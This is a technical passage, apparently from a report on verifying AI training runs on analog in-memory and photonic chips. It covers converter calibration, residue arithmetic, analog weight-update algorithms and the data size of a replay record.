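The IBM chip has two kinds of calibration settings, and a replay needs only the constants in the second digital stage. That stage applies them to the code each converter produces, so the verifier needs them to compute the corrected value. The other settings are registers in the analog part of each converter, which adjust its gain and make its response more linear. A replay doesn't need these because the code already includes their effect.

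In the numerical example, the constant is the factor of 0.1 that turns code 11 into 1.1. If the operator recalibrates the chip and the factor becomes 0.098, code 11 stands for 1.078, and the new weights are (0.5922, 0.4344) instead of (0.59, 0.43). A replay that used the right code with the old constant would not reproduce the new weights.

Le Gallo and colleagues calibrate their converters once and keep the settings for all networks, so recording the settings once at the start could be enough. They also describe a correction that changes over time, in which a chip can rescale all of a core's results by a common factor to compensate for conductance drift in its phase-change cells. If the chip computes this factor from its own measurements during a run, the factor is affected by noise, so the operator has to record either the factor or the codes used to compute it.

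The analog registers should still be recorded at least once and after every change. The replay doesn't use them, but anyone who later checks whether a code was plausible for a given signal will need them.

### Gain and saturation

Some processors also amplify the signal before they measure it. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents one such processor, which is photonic. The analog signal passes through an amplifier with gain G just before the converter, and a digital circuit divides by G afterwards. According to *A New Kind of Computer*, by the processor's maker, Lightmatter, the processor combines six chips in one package. Photonic cores carry out the matrix multiplications, and conventional electronics provide control and memory.

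Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware*, give the equations for this number format. Leaving out rounding in the digital part, output i of a layer is

y_i = (1/G) · Σ_j s_ij · Q(G · w_ij · x_j),

where j runs over the tiles, and w_ij and x_j are the blocks of weights and inputs after scaling. Q is the conversion, which rounds the signal and clips it at the ends of the range. The scale s_ij is the largest weight in the block times the largest input. The verifier can compute s_ij from digital values, but needs Q's output from the record, along with the gain if it ever changes. A code of 40 stands for 10 at a gain of 4, and for 5 at a gain of 8.

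The amplifier is needed because an analog sum has more bits than a practical converter can capture. With 8-bit weights, 8-bit inputs and 128 terms, the exact result takes about 22 bits. Doubling the gain lets the converter capture one more low-order bit but lose one high-order bit. This usually helps, since most results are too small to use the highest bits. A result that does use them saturates the converter, which then returns its highest or lowest code.

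The saturated code alone is enough for a replay. A separate saturation flag is needed if the chip reacts to saturation, for instance by repeating the product at a lower gain. The flag also helps when comparing codes with a physical model, because the actual signal could be far beyond the limit that a saturated code represents.

Lightmatter also reports that dedicated circuits have to stabilize roughly a million temperature-sensitive photonic elements. Readings inside these circuits do not need to be recorded if they affect training only through the output codes.

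### Tiles, cycles and repeated reads

One multiplication in the mathematical description of a network can involve many conversions. In *A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks*, Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues (2023) count about 29.4 million partial results for a single image passing through ResNet-50 on a 128 × 128 core. Each partial result is the output for one tile and requires at least one code.

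A single output may require more than one recorded code. In the model of Sun and colleagues, a core can process its inputs a few bits at a time, and digital adders combine the results from each cycle. An 8-bit input that enters two bits at a time would produce four codes. The IBM chip has a high-precision mode that handles the four combinations of positive and negative weights and inputs as separate operations, or phases. Le Gallo and colleagues used this mode in all their experiments. A record of raw codes must include every conversion, and must either label each one with its tile, cycle and phase or store them in a fixed order that lets the verifier identify them.

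The order in which the digital side adds the tile outputs matters too, because floating-point sums depend on it, as they do on GPUs. Integer sums can also depend on it if intermediate sums are clipped. For example, if every intermediate sum is clipped to an 8-bit maximum of 127, adding 100, 50 and −40 in that order gives 127 and then 87, while adding 100, −40 and 50 gives 110.

If the software fixes the schedule in advance, the operator can declare it once. If the chip instead assigns each tile to whichever core is free, the record must include the assignment for every step. The assignment also determines which core's calibration constants apply.

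Repeated reads raise a similar issue. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a small photonic core with nine inputs and three outputs. A single read had an average error of 19.4%, and averaging four reads reduced this to 10.9%. Further averaging helped less and less, and the error levelled off at about 3%, which the researchers attribute mostly to imperfectly set weights. The converters take two billion samples a second and the core processes about one billion input vectors a second, so each product is sampled about twice even without deliberate repetition. A programmable digital chip can reduce the number of samples before passing them to the main processor.

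If the chip always averages four reads in the same way, a replay needs only the average. The separate reads matter if the operator can choose which ones to record. In the numerical example, an operator who prefers the weights (0.61, 0.47) could repeat the multiplication until the converter returns 9, and then record only that reading. The record would contain a real converter output, but not a randomly chosen one. Fixing the number of reads in advance and recording all of them makes such selection harder to hide, but does not prevent the operator from altering the records.

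### What the digital part has to guarantee

Even with all these values recorded, a replay succeeds only if the rest of the step is deterministic and the verifier reproduces its arithmetic exactly. Luquin and colleagues consider the digital operations on an analog chip, including clipping and rounding, straightforward to model. This is plausible for a designer who has the specifications, but an outsider may find the modeling laborious, as did the researchers who had to work out the rounding rules of NVIDIA's GPUs from tests.

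Small differences in the arithmetic rules are enough to make a replay's results differ from the original run's. When Mirage converts numbers for its core, it cuts off surplus digits, so 3.7 would become 3. Basumallik and colleagues round to the nearest value, which would give 4, and round exact ties to the even neighbour. The IBM chip approximates the hyperbolic tangent, a common nonlinear function, with 18 straight-line pieces. It looks up the slope and offset for the relevant piece and evaluates the line in 16-bit arithmetic. A verifier who computed the function more accurately would get different activations.

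Training software can generate random numbers from a seed, for instance to shuffle the data or switch off random parts of the network. The verifier then needs the seed and the same generator, and the snapshot must contain the generator's current position. If a chip draws random bits from a physical noise source instead, the operator has to record the bits themselves.

### Cores that return exact integers

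If a core's results always equal the exact integer products, its converter outputs need not be recorded, because the verifier can compute those integers from the digital weights and inputs. An ordinary core could produce exact results only with a converter that captures every digit. For the 22-bit result above, one such conversion would take about 18 microjoules according to the formula that Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues use, or about 20 million times the energy of an 8-bit conversion.

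Their alternative is the residue number system, which Mirage also uses. It represents a whole number by its remainders, or residues, after division by several numbers called moduli, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the number 52 becomes (1, 2, 3). Every number from 0 to 104 has its own combination, since 3 · 5 · 7 = 105. Addition and multiplication work on each residue separately, so a chip can use one small analog core per modulus. The phase of a light wave suits this arithmetic because it returns to zero after a full turn, as a remainder does on reaching its modulus. Each residue stays smaller than its modulus, so converters with 6 to 8 bits can read it without losing digits.

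The method also makes the converter's output less sensitive to noise. A residue is a whole number, so its ideal signal lies midway between two thresholds, and only noise of more than half a converter step can change the code. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of a tenth of a step, and nothing else shifts the signal, the code changes in about one reading in 1.7 million. On an ordinary core with the same noise, two reads of the same signal differ about 11% of the time.

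An error rate of one reading in 1.7 million is still too high, because each of the 29.4 million partial results has four residues, and a single image would therefore produce about 67 wrong readings. A wrong residue can also cause a larger error than an ordinary wrong code. For example, if the converter returns 4 instead of 3 for the modulus 7, the residues (1, 2, 4) represent 67 instead of 52.

Demirkiran and colleagues therefore add redundant moduli. With an extra modulus of 11, the number 52 has the residue 8, while the wrong result 67 would have the residue 1, so the chip can detect the error. A second extra modulus of 13, for which the residue of 52 is 0, lets the chip correct it. The chip leaves out one residue at a time and checks whether a number in the allowed range fits all the others. This works only when it leaves out the residue for 7, and the number it finds is 52. In general,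 k redundant moduli let the chip detect up to k wrong residues and correct up to k/2 (rounded down).

For the record, the outcome of the correction makes all the difference:

- If the chip corrects the error, the result is the exact integer and needs no entry.
- If the chip detects an error that it cannot correct, it repeats the calculation. A successful repetition needs no entry either, but if the chip gives up after a set number of attempts and uses a wrong value, the operator must record that value.
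- If more than k residues are wrong and happen to form another valid number, neither the chip nor the operator notices. The training continues with a wrong value, and a replay without a record fails.

Let p_c, p_d and p_u be the probabilities of these three outcomes in one attempt. Even with unlimited repetitions, the probability of a wrong result does not fall below p_u/(p_u + p_c). Adding redundant moduli reduces this probability but requires more analog cores and converters.

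A trained network can tolerate many errors, but a single one makes an exact replay fail. In simulations by Demirkiran and colleagues, ResNet-50 kept more than 99% of its FP32 accuracy until the error probability reached about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, at which around 1,300 partial results per image are wrong. Training ResNet-50 for 90 passes over the roughly 1.28 million images in ImageNet would involve about 10¹⁶ partial results, assuming that training on an image takes three times as many as classifying it. Expecting less than one error in the whole run would therefore require an error probability below 10⁻¹⁶. For a segment with a million images, about 10⁻¹⁴ would be enough.

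The evidence for such cores comes from software models. Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with simulated 6-bit residues to an accuracy of 75.13%, compared with 75.80% for FP32, but they tested the effect of noise only on inference. The core that Meyer and colleagues fabricated uses ordinary numbers rather than residues and has errors of 10% or more, so photonic hardware may still need to become much more precise.

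Operators who want exact results today can do the in-memory multiplication with logic gates. Sun and colleagues describe this digital in-memory computing as deterministic. In their model, it outperforms analog cores on some types of layer, though large analog cores may use less energy on others.

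## What changes when the weights themselves are stored in analog devices?

So far, the weights have been digital numbers that the chip loads into its core for each multiplication. Many in-memory designs instead store the weights in the core itself, as the conductances of memory devices. The chip must then update them with electrical pulses whose effects vary, and no digital memory contains an exact copy of the result. A verifier can still replay all the digital work, but cannot reproduce the weights.

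### How a device responds to a pulse

The effect of a pulse depends on the device's current state. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model with weights between −1 and 1. Without random variation, an upward pulse adds δ(1 − w) to a weight w, and a downward pulse subtracts δ(1 + w). If δ = 0.05, both kinds of pulse move a weight of 0 by 0.05. At w = 0.8, an upward pulse adds only 0.01, while a downward pulse subtracts 0.09.

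Weights stored in analog devices can change in coarse steps. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 25 hafnium-oxide devices, which had about nine distinguishable levels each on average. One pulse therefore moves a typical device by roughly a ninth of its range.

The conductance of phase-change cells also drifts after a pulse, following G(t) = G(t₀)(t/t₀)^−ν, where t is the time since the pulse. If ν = 0.05, a cell loses 11% of its conductance between the first second and the tenth, and another 11% of the remainder by the hundredth. Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory*, found that every new pulse restarts the drift, so the cells of one array are all at different stages of it. Because of this drift and read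 noise, each multiplication uses a slightly different matrix even if the chip has sent no pulses in between.

### Mixed-precision training

Nandakumar and colleagues keep the imprecise weights in the array and add up the desired changes precisely in digital memory. Each weight has a digital accumulator, χ. Let q be the average change that one pulse causes. A training step then works as follows:

1. The core computes the forward and backward products, and the converters turn them into codes.
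2. Digital circuits multiply the error, the input and the learning rate, and add the result to χ.
3. They divide χ by q and drop the fraction. The result, p, is the number of pulses, and its sign gives the direction.
4. The chip sends the pulses and subtracts p·q from χ.

The chip never checks how far the device actually moved.

Suppose that q is 0.05 and training requires a change of 0.09 to a weight of 0.50. Since 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, the chip sends one pulse and carries forward a remainder, χ, of 0.04. A verifier with the converter record can recompute both the pulse command and χ exactly. However, the pulse may have moved the weight by 0.03 or 0.07 instead of 0.05, and χ would still be 0.04. The difference shows up only in later products. The table shows the next product, assuming an input of 4, a converter step of 0.1 and no other noise.

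| Actual change | Weight | Product | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.53 | 2.12 | 21 |
| 0.05 (nominal) | 0.55 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 0.07 | 0.57 | 2.28 | 23 |

If the record contains 23, the replay continues from 23, even if the verifier doesn't know that the weight was 0.57. A verifier who calculated the product from the nominal weight would get 22, and the replay would diverge. Because the record supplies every product, the verifier can replay the digital part without knowing the weights, but would need them to check whether 23 was the right code. The codes reveal the weights only indirectly. For example, with an input of 2, weights of 0.53 and 0.57 would both have given code 11.

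A snapshot of this design contains the accumulators and the rest of the digital state, but no exact weights. The verifier replays a segment and checks that the resulting accumulators match those in the next snapshot bit for bit. Shavit's procedure compares the weights instead.

Nandakumar and colleagues tested the method on a chip with phase-change cells, using 397,520 cells to store 198,760 weights. The network recognized 97.73% of handwritten test digits, compared with 98.30% for a fully digital version. The platform could read only one cell at a time, and software computed the products from the readings, so this was not quite a test of analog multiplication. A verifier with a record of those readings could have recomputed the products too, but this is no longer possible when the analog core does the multiplying.

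The experiment also periodically refreshed the weights, a step that a recorder could easily miss. Pulses can raise the conductance of a phase-change cell gradually but lower it only abruptly, so each weight was stored as the difference in conductance between two cells, one pulsed to increase the weight and the other to decrease it. Both conductances eventually approach their maximum. After every 100 images, the software checked for pairs in which one cell exceeded 8 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) while the difference was below 6 µS. It reset both cells and rewrote the difference with at most three pulses. This refresh doesn't affect χ, but a verifier who wants to reproduce the pulse commands needs the conductance readings that triggered it.

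### The Tiki-Taka family

Mixed-precision training requires digital arithmetic for every weight. Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, avoid most of this by collecting the gradients in analog devices too. Their Tiki-Taka algorithm represents the weights as W = γA + C, where array A collects recent gradients, array C learns more slowly, and γ is a fixed factor. It has five operations:

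1. The core computes the forward product, Wx.
2. It computes the backward product, Wᵀδ.
3. The chip adds the product of x and δ to A with pulses. Circuits turn each entry of x and δ into a random train of pulses, and a device changes only when pulses on its row and column coincide. If one train has a pulse in 50% of time slots and the other in 40%, they coincide in about 20%, so the average number of changes is proportional to the product.
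4. After a set number of examples, the chip reads one column of A by multiplying the array by a vector that contains a single 1.
5. The chip sends pulses to the same column of C, in proportion to the reading.

The results of the first, second and fourth operations pass through converters. The other two change conductances without returning a value. The verifier knows x and δ and can calculate the intended change to A, but not the actual one.

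A single reading of A can cover many pulses. In Rasch and colleagues' simulations of an image classifier, the busiest gradient devices received 0.5 to 4 pulses per example, depending on the settings. If the chip reads one of 512 columns after every second example, it returns to the same column after 1,024 examples. At these rates, one code would combine the effects of about 500 to 4,000 pulses.

The code differs from the sum of these pulses because random upward and downward pulses pull each device towards its symmetry point, where pulses in either direction change it by equal amounts. Tiki-Taka relies on this effect to make random fluctuations in the gradient fade from A, while a persistent gradient keeps a device away from its symmetry point. In simulations by Gokmen and Haensch with strongly asymmetric devices, networks trained inside the array by the ordinary method misclassified about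 15% of handwritten digits, compared with about 2% for networks trained with Tiki-Taka or digitally.

In the original algorithm, the digital part keeps almost no state from one example to the next. Apart from settings, counters and random-number generators, every digital value is computed from the converter codes of the current example. A replay could therefore start almost anywhere, but it would not build up a digital state that the verifier could check against a snapshot. To give the verifier something to compare, the operator would also have to record or hash the outgoing pulse commands.

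Later versions add a digital matrix H between the two arrays. The chip adds each reading of A to H, and when an entry of H exceeds 1 in magnitude, it sends one pulse to the corresponding weight device and resets the entry to 0. A replay must reproduce H exactly, just as it must reproduce the accumulators in mixed-precision training.

The second version of Tiki-Taka also subtracts a reference array that stores the symmetry points of A. In a test by Rasch and colleagues, reference errors of about 5% of the weight range raised the error of the learned weights from about 5% to 9%. Their AGAD algorithm (analog gradient accumulation with dynamic reference) replaces the reference array with a digitally computed running average of earlier readings. It also reverses the sign of the gradients at intervals and corrects the sign after reading, so that constant errors cancel. The digital reference helps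 a verifier because the replay can recompute it.

The pseudocode in *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2023) shows where randomness enters these algorithms. One variant reverses the signs at random, and since the signs affect H, the replay needs either the random seed or the signs themselves. The random pulse trains affect only the array, so the replay doesn't need them unless the verifier also wants to confirm the pulse commands.

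| Quantity | Mixed precision | Original Tiki-Taka | AGAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward products | Converter codes | Converter codes | Converter codes |
| Effect of one example on the stored gradient | Recomputable | No digital trace | No digital trace |
| Accumulated gradient | Recomputable | Converter codes, one column at a time | Converter codes, one column at a time |
| Pulse commands to the weight array | Recomputable, except refresh | Recomputable with the seed | Recomputable |
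| Actual change and drift of the weights | No digital trace | No digital trace | No digital trace |
| Digital training state per weight | One accumulator | None | Entry of H, running average, reference |

Operators would have a reason to choose AGAD, which leaves less of a digital trace than mixed precision, because its updates should be faster. Rasch and colleagues estimate that updating a 512 × 512 matrix takes 62 nanoseconds per example with AGAD and about 3,000 with mixed precision, based on calculations for an assumed chip rather than measurements. Mixed precision has its own advantages, such as supporting a wide range of optimizers.

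AGAD hardware is still very small. Lee and colleagues describe theirs as the first implementation. It stores H in digital memory and uses two analog arrays of 2 × 2 weights. It learned to copy a target weight of −0.5 along one diagonal, with a mean squared error of 0.005. Simulation work continues with *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026), which deals with imperfect references, and *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, which changes how the original Tiki-Taka routes and transfers gradients. Developers would have to adapt a recorder to each such change. They could try this without a chip, since the IBM simulator described in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit* (2023) includes mixed-precision training and several versions of Tiki-Taka.

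### Reading the weights out

An operator can get an approximate digital copy of the weights by measuring them. On the chip of Nandakumar and colleagues, each reading produced an 8-bit code and took one microsecond, so reading all 397,520 cells took at least 0.4 seconds. Doing this for every image would have added 6.6 hours to each pass through the 60,000 training images. Instead, after each image that led to a pulse, the researchers read the pulsed cells, the whole second layer and 1/250 of the first. Most of the first-layer readings were therefore somewhat out of date.

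A core that multiplies in parallel can read a whole column at once, as Tiki-Taka does with A. Rasch and colleagues assume that each product takes 40 nanoseconds, so reading a 512 × 512 array column by column would take about 20 microseconds. AGAD takes as long to update the array for 330 examples, so reading the array every 100,000 examples would hardly slow training.

Parallel readings are less precise, however, because the converter's range has to fit the sum of many weights. Gokmen and Haensch simulate a 9-bit converter that covers outputs from −12 to 12, while a typical weight lies between −0.6 and 0.6. If the range stays fixed, a single weight can produce only about 26 different codes. Their simulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, or 5% of the weight's range. Averaging 16 independent readings would reduce this to 1.25%. Averaging may help less in phase-change cells, where Nandakumar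 and colleagues attribute most of the read noise to 1/f noise. This noise is strongest at low frequencies, so a slow fluctuation can shift all 16 readings in the same direction. Averaging also does not remove a converter's calibration error, and the cells continue to drift after the read-out.

Some chips also read a device while writing to it. In write-and-verify programming, the chip sends a pulse, measures the conductance, adjusts the next pulse, and repeats until the reading is close enough to the target. Nandakumar and colleagues used this method to set the initial weights, with up to 20 rounds of about 2.5 microseconds each, but not to update them during training.

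To reproduce the pulses, the verifier needs a record of the verify readings, because each reading determines what the chip does next. These readings also make the weights look slightly more accurate than they are, because the chip stops at the first reading within the margin, and noise may have put it there. Suppose the target is 0.50, the margin is 0.02, and the actual weight is 0.53. A reading of 0.52 ends the procedure, although the weight is still outside the margin. Taking a new reading afterwards would avoid this bias.

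### What is the final model?

When training ends, the model exists as a set of conductances, which the operator cannot hash. The choice of what counts as the final model therefore matters to a verifier.

The operator could use the chip itself, which is the most efficient option, but the model then continues to change. The accuracy of Nandakumar and colleagues' network fell by only 0.3% in just over a month, although its individual weights drifted. Lee and colleagues report good retention over six months, but their graph, according to its caption, shows cells that changed by less than 15%, so it is weak evidence about the other cells.

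Alternatively, the operator can read the weights once and export the codes as a file. The file can be hashed and copied exactly, but reading the weights again a minute later would produce a slightly different file. The operator could also take several read-outs and choose the one that performs best on a test, unless the time and number of read-outs were fixed in advance.

A third option is to export the average of each weight over part of the training run. *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* reports that such an average performs better than the trained model. If the record contains the weight readings, a verifier can recompute the exported file bit for bit. But the array never held these averaged weights together, so none of the products recorded during training were computed with exactly these weights.

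An exported file can run on any digital computer, where everyone gets the same weights. If the operator loads it onto another analog chip, writing the weights introduces new errors. For resistive memory, Rasch and colleagues put these errors at 5 to 10% of the conductance range or more, so the model users run would again differ from the file the verifier checked.

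## How much data does the record contain?

The record contains far fewer numbers than there are multiplications in the training run, because an analog core adds up hundreds of products before a converter measures the sum. But a large run involves so many multiplications that a full record could still fill more hard disks than the industry ships in several years.

### Bits per multiply-add

Engineers count the work of a matrix product in multiply-adds. One multiply-add multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. Three quantities determine how much each multiply-add contributes to the record:

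- R is the number of products that the core adds up before a conversion, usually the number of rows in use.
- b is the number of bits in a code.
- s is the number of codes for each sum. It is 1 if the core processes whole inputs and weights at once and the converter reads each sum once.

The size of the record is then

b · s / R bits per multiply-add.

With R = 256, b = 8 and s = 1, this is 1/32 of a bit, or one byte for every 256 multiply-adds.

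R counts only rows that contribute to the sum. Le Gallo and colleagues split a layer with 2,016 × 224 weights into eight pieces of 252 × 224 to fit their 256-row cores, so R is 252. A layer with 64 inputs would have R = 64 on the same core and produce about four times as much recorded data per multiply-add. In the backward pass, the core sums over columns instead of rows, so R is the number of columns in use.

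Many designs have a much larger s because they cut inputs and weights into slices of a few bits. Every input slice is multiplied by every weight slice, and each combination needs its own conversion. *RAELLA* (Andrulis, Emer and Sze, 2023) compares two such designs for running trained networks. The first is an 8-bit version of ISAAC, an influential earlier accelerator. It feeds in inputs one bit at a time and spreads each weight over four columns, so a sum of 128 products produces 8 · 4 = 32 codes. At 8 bits per code, the record would take 2 bits per multiply-add, 64 times as much as in the example above.

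The second design, RAELLA, needs about 14 times fewer conversions. It sums over 512 rows and usually cuts weights into three slices. It first tries three larger input slices, and repeats a slice bit by bit only in columns where the 7-bit converter saturated. Saturation happens about 2% of the time, so an input takes 3.3 conversions per column on average instead of 8. This comes to 0.018 codes, or 0.13 bits, per multiply-add. The length of the record would depend on the data, but a verifier could tell from the saturated codes which columns the chip had repeated.

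### The data rate of one chip

A chip that performs 60 trillion operations a second does 30 trillion multiply-adds in that time, because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. With R = 256, b = 8 and s = 1, its converters produce 117 billion codes, or 117 GB, a second.

The IBM chip of Le Gallo and colleagues is about as fast as the one in the example, with a measured peak of 63.1 trillion operations a second. Its 64 × 256 converters deliver 16,384 pairs of 12-bit counts every 133 nanoseconds, so the raw record grows by 370 GB a second, three times as fast as in the example. In the chip's high-precision mode, a product takes 520 nanoseconds and has four phases. If the operator records a pair of counts for each phase, the data rate is nearly the same, at 378 GB a second, although the chip computes only about a quarter as many products a second.

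The peak figure covers only the analog multiplication. The digital unit in each core accepts one result per clock cycle, at no more than 400 MHz, so it needs at least 640 nanoseconds for 256 results. If every product has to pass through this unit, the chip can sustain only about 77 GB of raw codes a second. The chip's 418 internal links would also limit a recorder. Each carries at most 3.2 gigabits a second, for a total of 167 GB a second even if they carried nothing but the record.

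Digital AI chips move data faster than the 117 GB a second the example chip produces. NVIDIA specifies about 8 TB a second to memory for its B200 GPU, and 1.8 TB a second for its links to other GPUs, counting both directions. But the B200 also does nearly 40 times as many operations as the example chip. An analog chip with the B200's throughput would produce about 4.4 TB of codes a second, which is more than half the B200's memory bandwidth and more than twice its link bandwidth.

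Storage is much slower. A solid-state drive usually has four lanes of PCI Express, which carry at most about 16 GB a second in version 5 and twice that in version 6. One example chip would therefore need at least eight version 5 drives or four version 6 drives, and probably more, since many drives write more slowly than their connection allows. The chip would fill a 30 TB drive in just over four minutes and produce 10 petabytes a day.

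### The record of a large run

One hypothetical example is an analog training run of 10²⁵ operations, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Actual analog training remains far below this scale.

A layer's forward product, backward product and weight gradient take about equal amounts of work, so if the chip computes the gradient digitally, two thirds of the work passes through converters. The calculation is then:

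1. 10²⁵ operations are 5 × 10²⁴ multiply-adds.
2. Two thirds of these are 3.3 × 10²⁴.
3. At 1/32 of a bit each, they produce 1.04 × 10²³ bits, or about 13 zettabytes (13 billion terabytes).

Over a run of 100 days, this is 1.5 petabytes a second.

Attention multiplies activations by other activations, and an operator might prefer to do this digitally, which would lower the estimate slightly. *Memory Is All You Need* (Wolters, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts attention at less than 5% of the computation in GPT-3 with texts of 2,048 tokens, though the share grows with text length. Computing the weight gradient on the core as well, as Mirage does, would raise the total to about 20 zettabytes if R stays the same. With Tiki-Taka, reading one column of a 512 × 512 gradient array after every second example adds about a quarter to the number of codes produced by the forward and backward products.

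The chip's design makes a larger difference. The table applies the formula to several designs. The last column is for the same run with two thirds of the work on the core. ISAAC and RAELLA were not built for training, so their rows show only the effect of their conversion schemes.

| Design | R | b | s | Bits per multiply-add | Record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 rows, 9-bit codes | 512 | 9 | 1 | 0.018 | 7 ZB |
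| Example above | 256 | 8 | 1 | 0.031 | 13 ZB |
| IBM chip, one phase | 256 | 24 | 1 | 0.094 | 39 ZB |
| RAELLA | 512 | 7 | about 9 | 0.13 | 53 ZB |
| IBM chip, four phases recorded separately | 256 | 24 | 4 | 0.38 | 160 ZB |
| 8-bit ISAAC | 128 | 8 | 32 | 2 | 830 ZB |

The first row of the table combines the row count of the IBM core that Luquin and colleagues describe with the 9-bit precision that Wu and colleagues simulated.

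According to StorageNewsletter's *Total HDD Units Rise to 32 Million in 3Q24*, manufacturers shipped hard disks with a total capacity of 340 exabytes in the third quarter of 2024. At that rate, shipping 13 zettabytes would take more than nine years. This comparison leaves out solid-state drives and tape, and shipments may well have grown since. However, TrendForce's *Seagate Q3 Guidance Tops Estimates, Nearline HDD Capacity Fully Booked Through 2026* (2026) reports that customers had already reserved the year's production of nearline drives, the large hard disks that data centres use, so an operator could not simply buy up the supply.

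### Taller arrays and coarser converters

Adding up more products per conversion is the most effective way to shrink the record. The sum then covers a wider range and needs a more precise converter, but the required precision rises slowly. Sun and colleagues give a formula for this which, with their constants, becomes

b = B + ½ log₂ R,

where B is the number of input bits that the core processes at a time. Four times as many rows require only one more bit, because random positive and negative deviations partly cancel in a sum. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (2024) examines four variants of RAELLA that follow the same pattern:

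| Products per conversion | Converter bits | Record bits per product of slices |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6 | 0.047 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.014 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 9 | 0.0011 |

The tallest array would shrink the record by a factor of 43 if the layers are large enough to fill it. But a layer with 128 inputs would produce 9 bits per sum on the tallest array and only 6 on the smallest. A precise converter also wastes energy on small layers, so the two middle variants used the least energy over all layers of an image classifier.

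Chip designers and verifiers would make different choices about slicing. Each additional bit eventually quadruples the energy of a conversion, while the record grows only in proportion to b. To save energy, a designer may therefore replace one precise conversion with several coarse ones, which makes the record longer. The next table combines Sun and colleagues' formulas for precision and energy, assuming 8-bit inputs and 256 rows of one-bit weights.

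| Input bits at a time | Codes per sum | Bits per code | Record bits per sum | Conversion energy per sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 3.2 pJ |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 2.0 pJ |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.4 pJ |
| 8 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 14.6 pJ |

Feeding in four bits at a time uses the least conversion energy, and its record is only a third larger than the smallest one. Feeding in single bits uses more energy and produces a larger record. The option with the smallest record would use ten times as much conversion energy as four bits at a time, which few designers would accept.

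A chip can also use a coarser converter than the formula suggests and accept some errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of one converter step, removing the lowest bit of each code increases the total error from noise and rounding by about 11%, and removing the lowest two bits increases it by 47%. The chip must discard these bits before its digital part uses the codes, because a replay would fail if the record had fewer bits than the codes the chip used.

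Removing high bits is riskier because large sums then saturate. RAELLA's initial design used 4-bit slices and 512 rows, so the sums needed 17 bits, and 98% of them would have saturated a 7-bit converter. RAELLA reduced this to 0.1% by subtracting a constant from each group of weights, chosen so that positive and negative products nearly cancel, and by using smaller slices where necessary. Accuracy then fell by at most 0.14 percentage points across seven already trained networks. Without the constants, one compact image classifier lost 16 points.

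Researchers are still looking for ways to use fewer bits. Kavishwar and Shanbhag saved three bits in simulations of a sum of 256 products with one-bit inputs and weights. These sums are always whole numbers, so they placed the converter's thresholds between the most likely values instead of spreading them over the full range. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) proposes adjusting the gain inside the array, which also allows a coarser converter. If digital exponents determine the gain, a verifier can recompute it and the record becomes smaller. That paper's result comes from energy modelling, and RAELLA's accuracy figures are for inference, so training may not tolerate the same savings.

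### How far compression can go

Ordinary compression would not shrink the record much. If the sums follow a bell curve and the converter's range covers eight standard deviations, an 8-bit code contains about 7 bits of information. Even a perfect compressor using only this distribution would reduce the 13 zettabytes to about 11.5.

An operator could shrink the record further by predicting each converter output. A digital circuit computes the expected output from the weights and inputs, and the record stores only the difference between the actual output and the prediction. If the prediction is 118 and the converter returns 119, the entry is +1. Most differences are small, so a variable-length encoding can give them short entries.

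The noise sets a lower limit. Let σ be its standard deviation in converter steps. For Gaussian noise with σ of at least about half a step, the average information in each difference is approximately

½ log₂( 2πe (σ² + 1/12) ) bits.

The 1/12 is the variance that rounding to whole codes adds. No lossless method can use fewer bits on average, because the noise is random and the verifier cannot learn it any other way.

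| Noise in converter steps | Minimum bits per code |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 (calculated separately) |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.1 |

At one step of noise, the record of the illustrative run would shrink from 13 zettabytes to about 3.4, still enough to fill all the hard disks shipped in two and a half years at the 2024 rate. The last row corresponds to the strongest noise that Andrulis and colleagues tested, at which their 7-bit codes would still need more than 4 bits each.

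Prediction also defeats the purpose of the analog core, since the operator has to repeat every multiplication digitally. Compressing the record later would not avoid this work. The verifier would also have to repeat the multiplications to decompress the record, whereas a replay from uncompressed codes can skip the forward and backward products. The operator and verifier would have to compute exactly the same predictions, or the decoded values would be wrong.

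A rough prediction made with fewer bits would take less computation but shrink the record less. If its error has a standard deviation of four steps and is independent of noise with a standard deviation of one step, each entry needs about 4.1 bits instead of 2.1. Predictions are likely to be rough anyway if analog devices store the weights, since nobody knows those weights exactly. Le Gallo and colleagues found that the products from their chip were about as accurate as those of a digital processor with 3-bit to 4-bit weights.

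### Comparison with the activations

Training already moves a lot of data besides the weights. The chip has to keep each layer's activations from the forward pass to compute the weight gradient later. For wide layers, the record is much larger than these activations. The added data could be tolerable if the two were about the same size.

Take a layer with 4,096 inputs on a core with 256 rows. Each output is the sum of 16 partial results, and each of these has an 8-bit code, which makes 128 bits of record. The activation that the chip computes from them is typically a single 16-bit number, so the record is eight times as large. (A GPU rounding log would need only 1.6 bits for the same output.) For a layer with n inputs, the ratio of record to activations is

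b · s · n / (16 · R).

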